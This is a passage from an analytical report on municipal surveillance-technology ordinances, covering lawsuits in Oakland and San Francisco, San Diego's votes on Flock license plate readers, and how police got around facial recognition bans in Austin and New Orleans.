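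The petition also challenged two drone flights that police made in 2020 under the ordinance's emergency exception. One was during a planned search for which officers had a warrant, and the other was to look for a missing 12-year-old girl. Secure Justice argued that neither flight met the ordinance's definition of an emergency, and that police had not sent the council the report for either one. The argument that there was no emergency looks strong for the first flight, since officers who have time to get a warrant usually have time to plan without a drone. It is weaker for the second, because police could reasonably fear for a missing child before they have evidence of a specific threat.

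Joe Devries, the city's chief privacy officer, blamed "missteps and misunderstandings" and did not think the police were trying to thwart the commission. Either way, the commission could do little about it, because it had no lawyer or investigator of its own and its nine members were volunteers.

The council could have imposed the most direct penalty by taking the plate readers away. In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending their use for two years, but in May the council's Public Safety Committee told the police to hand over the missing information. San Diego's council has since shown that councils can withdraw authorisation in practice, but a council that values a tool may not want to give it up over a records dispute.

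Oakland changed its rules before the case ended. In October 2022 the council approved a compromise that cut retention back to six months, required quarterly reports, and provided $16,000 for software to produce them, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Oakland action on license plate readers tries to balance violent crime worries*. The City of Oakland's *Council President Pro Tempore Sheng Thao Announces Agreement Between OPD and Privacy* (2022) describes the compromise as an agreement between the police chief and Hofer. Secure Justice had asked the court to enforce the same six-month limit, so the suit probably helped, although the commission had also pressed for that limit outside court.

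The parties settled, and in March 2024 the city attorney asked the council to amend the settlement's terms on infrared cameras, according to a City of Oakland agenda item (2024). The city had promised to follow a revised police order on plate readers.

Hofer, by then a former commissioner, and Secure Justice sued again in November 2025. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports that they accused the city of breaking the new order "from the first day it went into effect". They also alleged that Oakland had violated state law by sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies, and that audit logs recorded millions of searches by outside agencies. This time they asked the court to stop the police from using the plate readers altogether.

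The Oakland Police Department had already denied one part of the wider accusation. In *OPD Response to San Francisco Standard Article* (2025), published that July, it stated that none of its members had taken part in the alleged sharing of plate data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The denial covers only what Oakland's own staff did and doesn't address a claim that outside agencies could search the data themselves.

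The second suit didn't stop the council from renewing the system. *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network amid sharp privacy* (Gokhale, 2025) reported in December that the council had voted to expand the camera network. The contract with the camera company Flock was worth $2.25 million over two years and covered nearly 300 plate readers, according to the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Flock. When Hofer first sued, Oakland had 35 readers, all mounted on police cars.

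### San Francisco's two cases

In May and June 2020, San Francisco police used live access to cameras belonging to a business association in the Union Square shopping district to watch protests over the murder of George Floyd. They had not asked the Board of Supervisors for approval. Three activists who had taken part in or supported the protests sued with help from EFF and the ACLU. They asked the court to order the city to enforce its ordinance, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Williams v. City and County of San Francisco (Illegal Surveillance)*.

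At a hearing in January 2022, more than a year and a half after the protests, the activists asked for judgment without a full trial. Biometric Update previewed the hearing in *San Francisco faces hearing for summary judgment in protestor surveillance lawsuit*. The court threw out the case, and the activists lost on appeal, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

Secure Justice brought the city's other main case, which tests the cure period. In June 2023 it sent the city formal notice that the police had missed a deadline, three and a half years earlier, for proposing policies for their older tools. The police didn't correct the failure within the 30 days allowed, and Secure Justice sued in July 2024.

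The complaint alleges that the police failed to give the required notice 42 times, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). It also alleges that they evaded the facial recognition ban by having outside agencies run searches for them. KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024) covered that allegation when the group filed the case.

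The Voice of San Francisco described the suit as ongoing in autumn 2025, more than two years after the notice, and the police had not yet cleared their backlog. Even if the suit succeeds, the police might keep their older tools, because the ordinance set no cut-off for them. The court might only order the police to submit the missing paperwork.

### Penalties that don't need a lawsuit

Excluding evidence puts convictions at risk, and police care more about convictions than paperwork. The NACDL counts three localities with this remedy: New Orleans, and Lawrence and Somerville in Massachusetts. None is in California, so the plaintiffs in Oakland and San Francisco could not rely on it.

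A recent constitutional case shows how excluding evidence works as a remedy. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes an Oklahoma deputy who began following a rental car only because it had California plates. The judge suppressed the evidence under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. A local exclusion rule could have the same result when a department breaches an ordinance, and the defendant would not have to prove a constitutional violation.

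Exclusion also lets defendants enforce the rules, and a defendant facing prison has a strong reason to look for violations. But the defendant first has to learn that police used the tool. Exclusion does nothing for people whom police watched but never charged, and it can let a guilty person go free because of a procedural mistake.

Staff discipline was mild in the clearest known case. A Seattle detective used Clearview AI, a service that matches faces against photos collected from the internet, outside the city's surveillance ordinance. The department reprimanded the detective.

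The way the violation came out is more worrying than the penalty, because someone outside the police found it through a public records request. Seattle's approval process, annual reports and outside reviewers all depend on departments declaring their tools, so they have nothing to review when a detective uses an undeclared service. A records request can reveal that use only if somebody suspects enough to ask, and if the department keeps the records and hands them over. Hofer's two years of requests in Oakland show how easily that can fail.

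Discipline can also make a wider problem look like the fault of a few people. San Francisco's police admitted getting around the facial recognition ban six times and blamed most of the violations on two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. Secure Justice claims the practice went beyond those six cases.

Whistleblower protection bars a city from punishing employees who report violations. It could help with detection, because colleagues may notice an undeclared tool long before an auditor does. Berkeley's law includes this protection, and so does the *Surveillance Technology and Community Safety Ordinance* of Sebastopol, a small city north of San Francisco. But the violations in Seattle and Oakland came to light through records requests and a commission's questions, so they aren't evidence that the protection works.

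### When the state sues

A state attorney general has staff and money that a small nonprofit lacks, and doesn't depend on being awarded legal costs. In October 2025, California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon under the state's 2015 plate-reader law, which forbids police to share plate data with agencies outside California.

State privacy law can be harder for private plaintiffs to use than for an attorney general, who generally doesn't need to find an injured driver before enforcing a state law against a city. In July 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive a class action against a company that supplies plate readers. It held that collecting plate data is not in itself a harm, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *San Diego appeals court finds that license plate data collection alone* (2026).

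But the attorney general's suit rests on state law, and the San Francisco police's duty to write a policy for their GPS trackers comes from the city's Chapter 19B, not from state law. State enforcement can therefore address illegal data sharing but not a missing impact report. It also depends on the attorney general's priorities. Secure Justice took Oakland to court, and Davis Vanguard reports its claim that Oakland's violations continued despite the attorney general's directives.

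### Are private suits worth the cost?

In September 2025, San Francisco supervisor Matt Dorsey and two colleagues proposed to stop awarding legal costs to plaintiffs who win lawsuits under the city's ordinance. He argued that the ordinance encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits" that had already wasted hundreds of thousands of taxpayer dollars, and that advocates had written an overly detailed law and then stood to profit by suing over it.

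He has a point about the detail. A department can break an ordinance with dozens of filing duties in dozens of ways, and some of the 42 alleged failures may have harmed nobody. The city also has to pay its lawyers even when it wins, as it did in the protest case.

The argument about baseless suits is less convincing, because the ordinance awards costs only to plaintiffs who win. The lawyers in the protest case lost, so they were awarded no costs. The city can also avoid a suit by correcting the violation within 30 days. When an older tool has no approved policy, the missing paperwork is serious, because the Board has set no rules for officers to follow.

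EFF replied that officials who are supposed to police other officials rarely have the resources to do it and often don't want to expose their peers. 48 Hills adds that the district attorney works with the police and the city attorney represents them, so both have conflicts of interest. EFF also says San Francisco's police knowingly ignored a California law that requires elected officials to approve military equipment but has no enforcement mechanism. EFF has sued under the ordinance, so it isn't neutral, but Dorsey's proposal doesn't name anyone who would bring these cases instead.

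The award of legal costs matters especially in San Francisco because a plaintiff who wins gets no damages. In an ordinary injury case, a lawyer can take a share of the client's compensation. Without damages or an award of costs, plaintiffs would have to pay their lawyers themselves or find some who work for free, and few residents could afford to sue.

Hofer, the most persistent of these plaintiffs, didn't think lawsuits were enough either. In 2021 he told The Oaklandside that he doubted Oakland's model could work at all without an inspector general whose full-time staff could access the data and question departments. Seattle's privacy office then had 18 employees, three of whom worked full time on the city's surveillance ordinance, while Oakland relied on volunteers and one official with other duties.

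San Francisco may be moving the other way. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Dorsey's bill was still pending in 2026. Lee Hepner, who helped write the ordinance, warned that the separate plan to audit departments only every five years could also weaken the right to sue. By the time an auditor found a violation, the department might have lawfully erased the data, and the deadline for suing might have passed.

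## Do the reviews stop or change anything?

Critics of surveillance ordinances call the council's vote a rubber stamp, and most of the votes in San Diego support that view. The city council approved the first two tools it considered under its ordinance, against the unanimous advice of the advisory board members who voted. In December 2025 it renewed all 54 of the police department's tools at once. Eleven months later it ended two of them, a network of 500 license plate readers and the streetlight cameras that came with it, and kept the rest.

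Reviews can have an effect even when the approval rate is high. Marlow reported that some police departments drop a tool because they expect a hostile hearing, so it never reaches a vote. Others get their tool but have to accept tighter rules. But a council that votes on 54 tools together can't give much thought to any one of them. Following a single tool through the process is more informative than the approval rate, and San Diego's plate readers are the fullest case.

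| Date | Who voted | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2023 | Privacy Advisory Board | Reject the cameras and plate readers | 6–0 |
| 1 August 2023 | City Council | Approve the cameras | 7–2 |
| 1 August 2023 | City Council | Approve the plate readers | 6–3 |
| 5 November 2025 | Privacy Advisory Board | Stop using the plate readers until police make changes | Unanimous |
| 9 December 2025 | City Council | Renew all 54 police tools | 5–3 |
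| 16 November 2026 | City Council | End the plate readers | 7–0 |
| 16 November 2026 | City Council | End the streetlight cameras | 5–2 |

### What San Diego's board warned of in 2023

San Diego's ordinance, which the council passed in August 2022, grew out of an earlier fight over cameras. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights that would measure traffic and find free parking spaces. About 3,000 of them contained cameras, but the police didn't notice them for more than a year. Officers began using the footage in 2018, residents protested, and the network was shut off in 2020. This account of the cameras comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a refugee and immigrant group that campaigned against them.

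The following March, the police proposed 500 new streetlight cameras with plate readers. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board had only just begun work. In June, all six members present voted to reject the proposal, according to the board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2023).

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board explained its reasons in a memo, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*. The police had not named the plate-reader supplier or produced a contract, so the board couldn't check who else might receive the data. It pointed out that some plate-reader companies had data-sharing arrangements with immigration authorities. The police had listed other cities that used such systems but gave no evidence of how well the systems worked. The choice of locations was also hard to follow, since one council district had the second-lowest number of crimes in 2022 but was due to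 get the third-highest number of cameras.

Board members also objected to the draft use policy because it gave examples of permitted uses without limiting the police to them. They wanted a complete list to prevent "scope creep". They had offered to help the police correct the documents, but the police had not responded to their requests to meet.

Most of these were complaints about missing information, which the police could have supplied if the council had delayed its approval. Instead, the council approved both tools on 1 August, according to GovTech's *San Diego City Council Approves Smart Streetlights Network*. Council member Sean Elo-Rivera, who voted no, called it "a bad look" to overrule a board whose members the council had unanimously appointed for their expertise. The council reserved a separate vote on the contract, which it approved in November.

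Two of the board's worries proved justified. On 29 December, six weeks after the final approval, outside agencies gained unauthorised access to San Diego's plate data. They searched it nearly 13,000 times before the access ended on 17 January. Mayor Todd Gloria later blamed a configuration error, according to KPBS (2025). The board could not have foreseen the error, but a review of the company's sharing features before the vote might have caught it. The other worry, about open-ended uses, came up again three years later and helped to end the programme.

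### The 2025 renewal

In the plate readers' first year, San Diego had almost no independent review. By July 2024, the board had lost so many members that it couldn't meet, KPBS reported in *San Diego's surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024). One former member accused Gloria's administration of delaying appointments to stifle oversight. Whether or not that is true, a mayor who strongly supported the cameras could weaken the board reviewing them by leaving seats empty.

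The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board was meeting again by 2025. In April it recommended that the council approve the police's annual report with modifications, but complained in its *San Diego Police Department's 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025) that the police measured results inconsistently. A draft of its advice on the plate readers recommended approval, provided that the police made a list of changes. By November the board had taken a tougher position, and the final version, *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), recommended that the police stop using the readers until they had made the changes. The draft would have let the police keep using them in the meantime, however long the changes took.

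The board's main demands were ordinary ones for a city that hires a company to hold sensitive data. It wanted Flock, the plate-reader supplier, to state in writing that it had followed the city's policy and shared nothing beyond what the police had reported, because the city had no practical way to check who had accessed the data on the company's rented servers. It wanted someone qualified to read the security audits that Flock commissioned, since nobody at the city appeared to be doing so and the audit the board saw had not covered privacy. It also wanted the police to answer residents' complaints and put in writing which security tasks were theirs and which were the city technology department's.

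A week later the council's Public Safety Committee voted unanimously to disregard this advice, Tamrat reported in the San Diego Voice & Viewpoint. The full council renewed the tools on 9 December after hours of testimony, mostly from opponents.

Before that vote, Police Chief Scott Wahl had to explain an error in the department's annual report, which stated that nobody had gained unauthorised access to the plate data. He acknowledged the 13,000 searches, the system's worst known failure, only when council member Henry Foster asked about them, and called the omission "an honest miss". The council renewed the system knowing that the report was wrong.

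The police had a case for keeping the license plate readers. They said the readers had helped in about 600 investigations and more than 400 arrests, including those of six homicide suspects, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). They also said the readers had contributed to a fall of more than 20% in vehicle theft between 2023 and 2024. Even Elo-Rivera didn't dispute that the system worked. But these figures don't show how many of the cases the police would have solved without the readers, or how much theft would have fallen anyway. The board had asked for a modest improvement, to report the total number of homicides that year alongside the 11 homicide cases in which the readers had assisted.

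### How the votes changed

In mid-2026 a majority of the council again voted to keep the Flock contract. On 13 October Stephen Whitburn, who had supported the plate readers several times, called for their removal. He said many residents feared the federal government was using Flock cameras to find immigrants. His switch gave opponents a majority, as McWhinney (2026) reported in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*. The next week, a council committee voted to end the programme.

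Bowen (2026) noted in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* that the mayor could veto the decision, so a majority might not have been enough to end the program. Mayor Gloria said that month that limiting the readers would make "life easier for criminals". Five of the nine council members can renew a tool, but ending one that the mayor wants to keep takes six.

The sixth vote came after McWhinney (2026) reported on 12 November, in *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim*, that internal affairs investigators had used the plate readers in 2025. They suspected an officer of a sexual relationship with a woman he had met on a domestic violence call, and had the data searched for his car and hers. The search didn't show the two cars near each other. Location data from his patrol car later placed it at her home, according to The Dispute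 Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026).

The department said that internal affairs had used the readers in six misconduct cases and that its policy allowed this. It had good reason to investigate the officer, and six cases are few compared with 13,000 unauthorised searches. But to investigate him, the police had looked up the movements of a woman who was a crime victim. A complete list of uses, which the board had asked for in 2023, could have settled in advance whether the policy permitted this.

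Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, who had both voted for renewal in 2025, withdrew their support. Council President Joe LaCava moved the annual review forward from December to Monday 16 November. On the Friday before, Gloria announced that he wouldn't use his veto, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of a KPBS article. By then the opponents had enough votes to override a veto.

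The seven San Diego City Council members present all voted to end the plate readers. They voted 5–2 to end the streetlight cameras and renewed dozens of other police tools, NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reported. By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were shutting the system down. The police keep any plate records they had already saved as evidence, and the city is having the rest deleted. Ubicquia, which supplied the cameras, agreed to remove them without charge.

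The annual review helped the opponents by guaranteeing them another vote within a year of their defeat in 2025, and by putting the authorisation to use plate readers in question as well as the contract. San Diego's police now can't replace Flock with another company's plate readers unless the council approves the technology again.

The review was less useful for finding out what the police had done. The department's report left out the unauthorised searches, and a journalist revealed the internal affairs cases. The members who switched also did not say that the costs had come to outweigh the benefits, which is the ordinance's test. Whitburn spoke about fear of immigration enforcement and Campillo about broken trust. These are legitimate reasons for an elected council to act, but members could have acted on them without an impact report.

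### Oakland kept its cameras

Oakland's council, which has similar powers, faced a similar choice about Flock one week after San Diego's renewal in 2025. Flock's cameras had come to Oakland in 2024 through the state highway patrol, which hired the company to install 480 in the city and on nearby highways. Oakland's police now wanted the city to have its own contract with Flock, to keep the city's plate readers running and add 40 cameras with live video.

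More than 100 people signed up to speak when the proposal reached the council's Public Safety Committee in November, and most opposed it. A police lieutenant described a few crimes the cameras had helped solve but gave no total. The committee split 2–2, so the contract would not go to the full council, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025).

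Four weeks later the full council voted on the contract anyway and approved it 7–1. According to the list of votes in Local News Matters, Rowena Brown, who had voted against the contract in committee, now voted for it, and only Carroll Fife voted against it.

Repeated votes can help either side. Oakland's police failed in committee but won a month later. Opponents in San Diego lost in December 2025, but campaigner Homayra Yusufi of PANA said then that the next annual report would give them "another bite at the apple". Police departments can use paid staff to prepare each new attempt, while their opponents mostly rely on volunteers and nonprofit groups. San Diego's campaigners were unusually well organised, with more than 60 groups and unions in their coalition.

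Both councils heard from large crowds, mostly opponents, in late 2025 and still approved the cameras. San Diego's council changed course when three of its members changed their minds.

### Changes short of refusal

Reviews change the rules for a tool more often than they remove it. Oakland's 2022 compromise on keeping plate records is one example. In San Diego, a police lieutenant told the board in June 2025 that the department had reviewed its plate-reader policy at the board's suggestion, to bring it closer to the state law on sharing plate data (McAndrew, 2025, *Update on Automatic License Plate Reader (ALPR) Use Policy and Audit Improvements*).

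The 2025 renewal added two conditions, both proposed by city staff. Flock and other contractors had to tell the city within 24 hours of receiving a federal or out-of-state warrant for plate data, and the police had to audit the system weekly instead of quarterly.

More frequent audits are an improvement. Outside agencies had unauthorised access for 20 days, which could easily fall between two quarterly audits, while weekly audits would have given auditors at least two chances to notice. But auditors compare searches with the policy. If the police believe the policy allows internal affairs to look up a crime victim's car, their own auditors would pass that search however often they checked.

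The police also agreed to "accept or consider" most of the board's recommendations, in Axios's words, but agreeing to consider a recommendation commits them to very little. The board depended on the city to tell it which tools existed. In the month of the renewal, the city acquired another Flock product, which combines police data from several sources, without telling the board or the council. The city had decided that its ordinance didn't apply, according to Axios's *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026).

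### Does a review make surveillance look acceptable?

Some opponents of police surveillance think these laws do harm even when everyone follows them. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group, and its partner Free Radicals want to abolish forms of police surveillance. They argue that transparency, training and oversight leave the wider system intact.

Southerland, who shares the aim of abolition, explains how a review could entrench a tool. The law gives the police a series of steps, and once they have completed them, they can answer any complaint by saying that the community has examined the technology and the council has approved it.

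San Diego's police announced in November 2023 that their "crime-solving cameras" were the first tools authorised under the city's surveillance ordinance (San Diego Police Department, *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight*, 2023). The city's advisory board had voted to reject the cameras five months earlier. Mayor Todd Gloria still described San Diego's safeguards as among "the strongest" in the country on the day he gave up his veto.

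Southerland accepts much of the criticism. He studied Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco, using news reports, public records and conversations with people who carry out the laws. Apart from outright bans, he found "scant evidence" that the laws had been central to stopping any police technology, and he thinks they were never really designed to do that. The weaknesses he lists include advisory bodies with too little power and capacity, poor representation of the public, and reviews that put form over substance.

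He still thinks campaigners should use the ordinances. He thinks critics overlook the value of forcing the police to disclose their surveillance technology and defend it in public. He compares the ordinances with the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which civil rights lawyers used to end legal segregation even though it was part of the system they were fighting. He calls the ordinances a possible "ratchet", a device that turns only one way, and wants campaigners to combine them with protest to push for larger changes.

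San Diego, which was not among his four cities, offers some support for this. The coalition that fought the first streetlight cameras helped write the ordinance, lost two major votes under it and won the third. But in the meantime, the police used 500 cameras with official approval for almost three years. A ratchet should also hold its position, but San Diego's council had brought streetlight cameras back only three years after the city shut down the first network.

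The critics' argument applies best to the dozens of tools that the council renewed on the night it ended the plate readers. Most of the public comment that evening was about Flock, but the police can cite the renewal whenever somebody objects to one of the other tools.

In most cities, however, the likely alternative is no review at all, because few members of any council would vote for abolition. San Diego set up its first camera network without a review, and residents didn't learn for years that their streetlights could film them. Giving the police an approval they can boast about seems less harmful than that.

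### Would the cameras have come down anyway?

San Diego may well have removed its second camera network even without a surveillance ordinance, since it shut down its first network two years before it had one. The police had used the first network for about two years and the second for almost three, so the ordinance didn't make removal any faster. It did let residents argue about the second network before it was installed. It may also have saved the city money, because in 2023 San Diego was still paying interest on a loan for the first network, which no longer worked.

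Concern about plate readers has also spread beyond the cities with strong review laws. The Policing Project's *Q&A with Culver City Mayor Freddy Puza on Regulating ALPRs* describes an "unprecedented number" of places restricting how police use the readers and share the data. It attributes this to the Trump administration's immigration enforcement. Pflugerville, Texas, cancelled its Flock contract before it passed its surveillance act.

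Councils have other powers. In Mountain View, California, the council voted unanimously in February 2026 to end the city's Flock contract, after the cameras had been off for three weeks, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026). In Los Angeles, a council committee recommended in October 2026 that the council veto a free three-month trial of 30 plate readers that the city's police commissioners had already approved, according to MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026).

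Where a council has no vote on a tool, though, the police can bring it back when the public loses interest. New York's police acquired Digidog, a robot dog, in August 2020 and used it about half a dozen times, including at a public housing building. Videos of it spread online, members of Congress condemned it, and the department gave it up in 2021. Southerland doubts that the outcry would have succeeded without the nationwide protests against police violence at the time. Two years later the police put the robot back in service without needing the city council's permission. San Diego's police would need their council's permission to bring back their plate readers, but a majority of a future council could grant it.

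## Do bans on facial recognition hold?

Bans on facial recognition do not hold reliably. Police officers in San Francisco, Austin and New Orleans got face searches that their cities' laws prohibited or appeared to prohibit, and in each city someone outside the department ran the software. A ban can fairly easily stop a city from buying facial recognition, because a purchase leaves a contract, but it is much harder to stop a detective from emailing a photo to an officer in the next town who can run the search.

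### What a ban has to cover

San Francisco's 2019 ban covers information obtained through facial recognition as well as the software itself. If it covered only the software, police could comply and still have another agency run searches for them.

The supervisors soon had to relax the rule on owning the software. Phones that unlock by recognising their owner's face contain facial recognition, so the original text made ordinary city phones illegal. Since December 2019, departments have been allowed to buy such products if they leave the function switched off. The exception is sensible, but it makes a breach harder to detect, because an auditor now has to check a device's settings as well as the invoice. Proposition E added another exception in 2024 for police drones in vehicle pursuits, and the San Francisco Controller's Office notes that those drones could include facial recognition.

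The bans differ most in how they treat facial recognition results that local police did not request. If another police force identifies a murder suspect using the technology and sends over the name, few councils want their own officers to ignore it.

| City | May officers ask others for a search? | May they use a result they didn't ask for? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | No | Yes, if the department logs it in its annual report |
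| Berkeley | No | No, they must delete it |
| Boston | No | Yes, as evidence about a specific crime |
| New Orleans, 2020 ban | No | Yes, if no city official knew of the search |
| Austin | No, except in an emergency | No, except in an emergency |

New Orleans's condition about police knowledge, quoted in The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, is stricter than Boston's rule, at least on paper. A standing arrangement in which police know that someone is running searches for them would violate it, even if no officer had requested a particular search. In Austin, the city manager must approve any emergency exception.

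If a city bans facial recognition but allows the use of results it didn't request, the legality of a search can depend on who contacted whom first. That is hard to establish months later, especially if the contact was by phone.

### Asking the police next door

MacMillan (2024), a reporter at The Washington Post, found the best evidence of officers getting around bans by going to outside agencies. San Francisco's police had asked other agencies for at least five face searches since 2019, to look for suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases. Two officers had sent requests to a fusion centre, an office where several police agencies share intelligence, and one of them had also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match.

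A police spokesman conceded that the requests broke the ordinance. The city did not penalize the department. The department said its internal investigators had examined all five cases, but it would not say whether it had disciplined anyone. By the time Secure Justice sued that July, the department had admitted to six cases.

San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, told MacMillan that police commonly used a less direct method, sending other agencies "be on the lookout" fliers with suspects' photos. Those agencies might then run a search and reply without being asked. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In a 2020 case, the regional fusion centre supplied a face match for a man charged with illegally firing a gun. The police said they had not requested the search and had identified him by other means. The centre's director said his analysts always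 pass on any lead they get, so the method Boudin described could work without anyone arranging it.

After the city's 2020 ban, Austin's officers received the results of at least 13 face searches, all from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that had an account with Clearview AI. Austin officers explicitly asked for a search at least six times between May 2022 and January 2024. In at least seven other cases, it wasn't clear whether they had asked. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin officers passed his name around as someone who could help. One detective wrote to him on the advice of the Austin department's robbery unit, which suggests that knowledge of the practice wasn't limited to a few rule-breakers.

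Some of the Austin searches produced suspects. In one reply, an officer thanked Leander and wrote, "That's him!" Austin's police department said that neither it nor the city had authorised the searches and that it would review them for violations.

Austin's council had foreseen the problem and banned "information obtained" from facial recognition, so careless drafting can't explain the breach. San Francisco's violations appeared in an annual report that the surveillance ordinance required, while The Post needed public records requests and confidential sources to find Austin's.

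Defendants rarely learn that police ran a facial recognition search. Police treat a match as a lead rather than evidence, investigators seldom mention it in their reports, and prosecutors in most places don't have to disclose it.

### New Orleans bans the technology, then brings it back

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, a month after the local news site The Lens revealed that the city's police had been getting face searches from the FBI and the state police. For years, the city had denied using the technology. When the ACLU asked for records, the city first replied that the police department did not "employ" facial recognition software. The police superintendent said he hadn't known his officers had access to it.

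The council voted 6–1 for the ban. It had removed a much broader system of approvals and regular reports from the original draft.

New Orleans's ban lasted about a year and a half. As homicides rose and the police force shrank, the mayor, the police and a coalition of local businesses and groups pressed the council to reverse it. In July 2022 the council voted, 4–2 by most accounts, to allow face searches for 39 listed crimes (Insurance Journal, 2022). The ACLU of Louisiana objected in *ACLU Louisiana issues statement after New Orleans City Council reverses surveillance* that the new rules did not ensure that the public would learn of violations.

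Two weeks later, the council required the police to report their searches every quarter. The draft would also have made officers get a judge's approval for each search. The council dropped that requirement after the criminal court's judges said they didn't understand the technology well enough, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

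Under the 2022 rules, an officer must try every other way of identifying a suspect and get a supervisor's permission before requesting a facial recognition search. The department sends a still image to the state's fusion centre, where examiners use software to compare it with a database. They return a match only if at least two of them agree. The ordinance forbids using facial recognition as a general "surveillance tool" to track people in public.

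The required reports showed very little use. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) describes a consultant's analysis of the first nine months. Officers made 15 requests, all to identify Black people, and the centre ran 13 searches. Five returned a possible identity. Two were bad matches, and a third identified a man who hadn't been near the homicide, so the police arrested somebody else. The other two cases were still open, and no search had led to the arrest of the person it identified.

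The figures for 2023 were hardly better. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that a federal audit counted 19 requests that year, one of which produced a match that helped investigators. Several investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to ask again because the process was slow and rarely found anyone.

These numbers are too small to measure the software's accuracy, but they show that the council's reporting rule worked for searches that went through the official channel. Council members could see how many searches there were, whom they concerned and what resulted. However, officers already had a faster way to find people.

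### A private camera network

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. It has about 5,000 cameras, mostly on homes, businesses and churches, and about 200 of them can recognise faces. Lagarde compiles a watch list himself, partly from police mugshots. When a camera matched a passer-by with someone on the list, the system sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones, and officers went to make an arrest.

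The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (May 2025) revealed that police had used these live alerts for two years. Project NOLA claimed its facial recognition had contributed to at least 34 arrests. Over roughly the same period, police told the council about one arrest from facial recognition. None of the Project NOLA cases appeared in the mandatory reports. In most of the cases for which The Post got detailed police records, those records didn't mention the face match either. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges, although the council had limited the technology to violent crime and missing people.

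Some officials argued that nobody had broken the law, because the police neither owned the cameras nor had a contract with Lagarde. The district attorney, Jason Williams, who had helped write the 2020 ban as a council member, compared the alerts to a resident looking out of her window and reporting a crime. The 2022 rules lend some support to this comparison, because they let police use facial recognition evidence that someone volunteers.

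But unlike a resident at her window, Lagarde's cameras sent automatic alerts to an app that officers had installed to receive them. Officers also went to Lagarde for help. In one case, a detective investigating a snatched phone sent him pictures of the suspect. Lagarde used clothing recognition to find better footage and facial recognition to suggest a name. After the detective got a warrant, Lagarde put the man on the watch list, and within days the cameras found him. A police sergeant said the detective had asked only for video. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not the facial recognition.

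### The pause that didn't quite stop it

Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the app alerts in April 2025, after one of her captains questioned whether they were legal. The Post had started asking for records two months earlier. But Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts, and Lagarde said they passed suspects' locations to police by phone, text and email.

Kirkpatrick asked the council for looser rules, and she had a strong recent example to support her request. When ten inmates escaped from the city's jail in May, Project NOLA's system spotted two of them in the French Quarter within minutes of the public alert, and police soon caught both, according to the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value*.

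Two council members proposed an ordinance that would have let the police or an outside operator scan public places live and send alerts. It would have barred using the data for immigration enforcement (Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*). One of the sponsors, Oliver Thomas, withdrew it in August 2025. His mayoral campaign told Axios that the proposal needed more study, partly because of a new state law on immigration enforcement (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025)). An ACLU official told NPR she worried that if the city built its own system, a local ordinance couldn't stop the state or federal government from taking it over. But without a clearer ban on using the nonprofit's matches, she said, the city had "defaulted to a private model" (Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces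 in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025)).

Project NOLA has been quicker than the council to cut off police access. In September 2025 it suspended officers' remote access to its cameras because someone had given homicide footage to a television production company. It restored access after Kirkpatrick visited in November but left the live face alerts off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. Lagarde argues that the businesses and residents who host his cameras provide accountability because they can unplug them, but the people he is searching for are passers-by, who have no such control.

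Officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects to locate in November 2025, seven months into the pause. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) bases this on emails that Matthew Wollenweber, a local security engineer, obtained through records requests. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, infers that the searches continued into 2026. That is plausible but unproven, because Wollenweber had received no records from after November.

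The department argued that sending a photo to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition, and it dismissed Wollenweber's complaints on that ground. The city had drawn much the same distinction in 2020, when it denied "employing" software that the state was running for its detectives. Wollenweber adds in an opinion article, *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras*, that the police claimed to have no records of using facial recognition, even though they had been reporting searches to the council.

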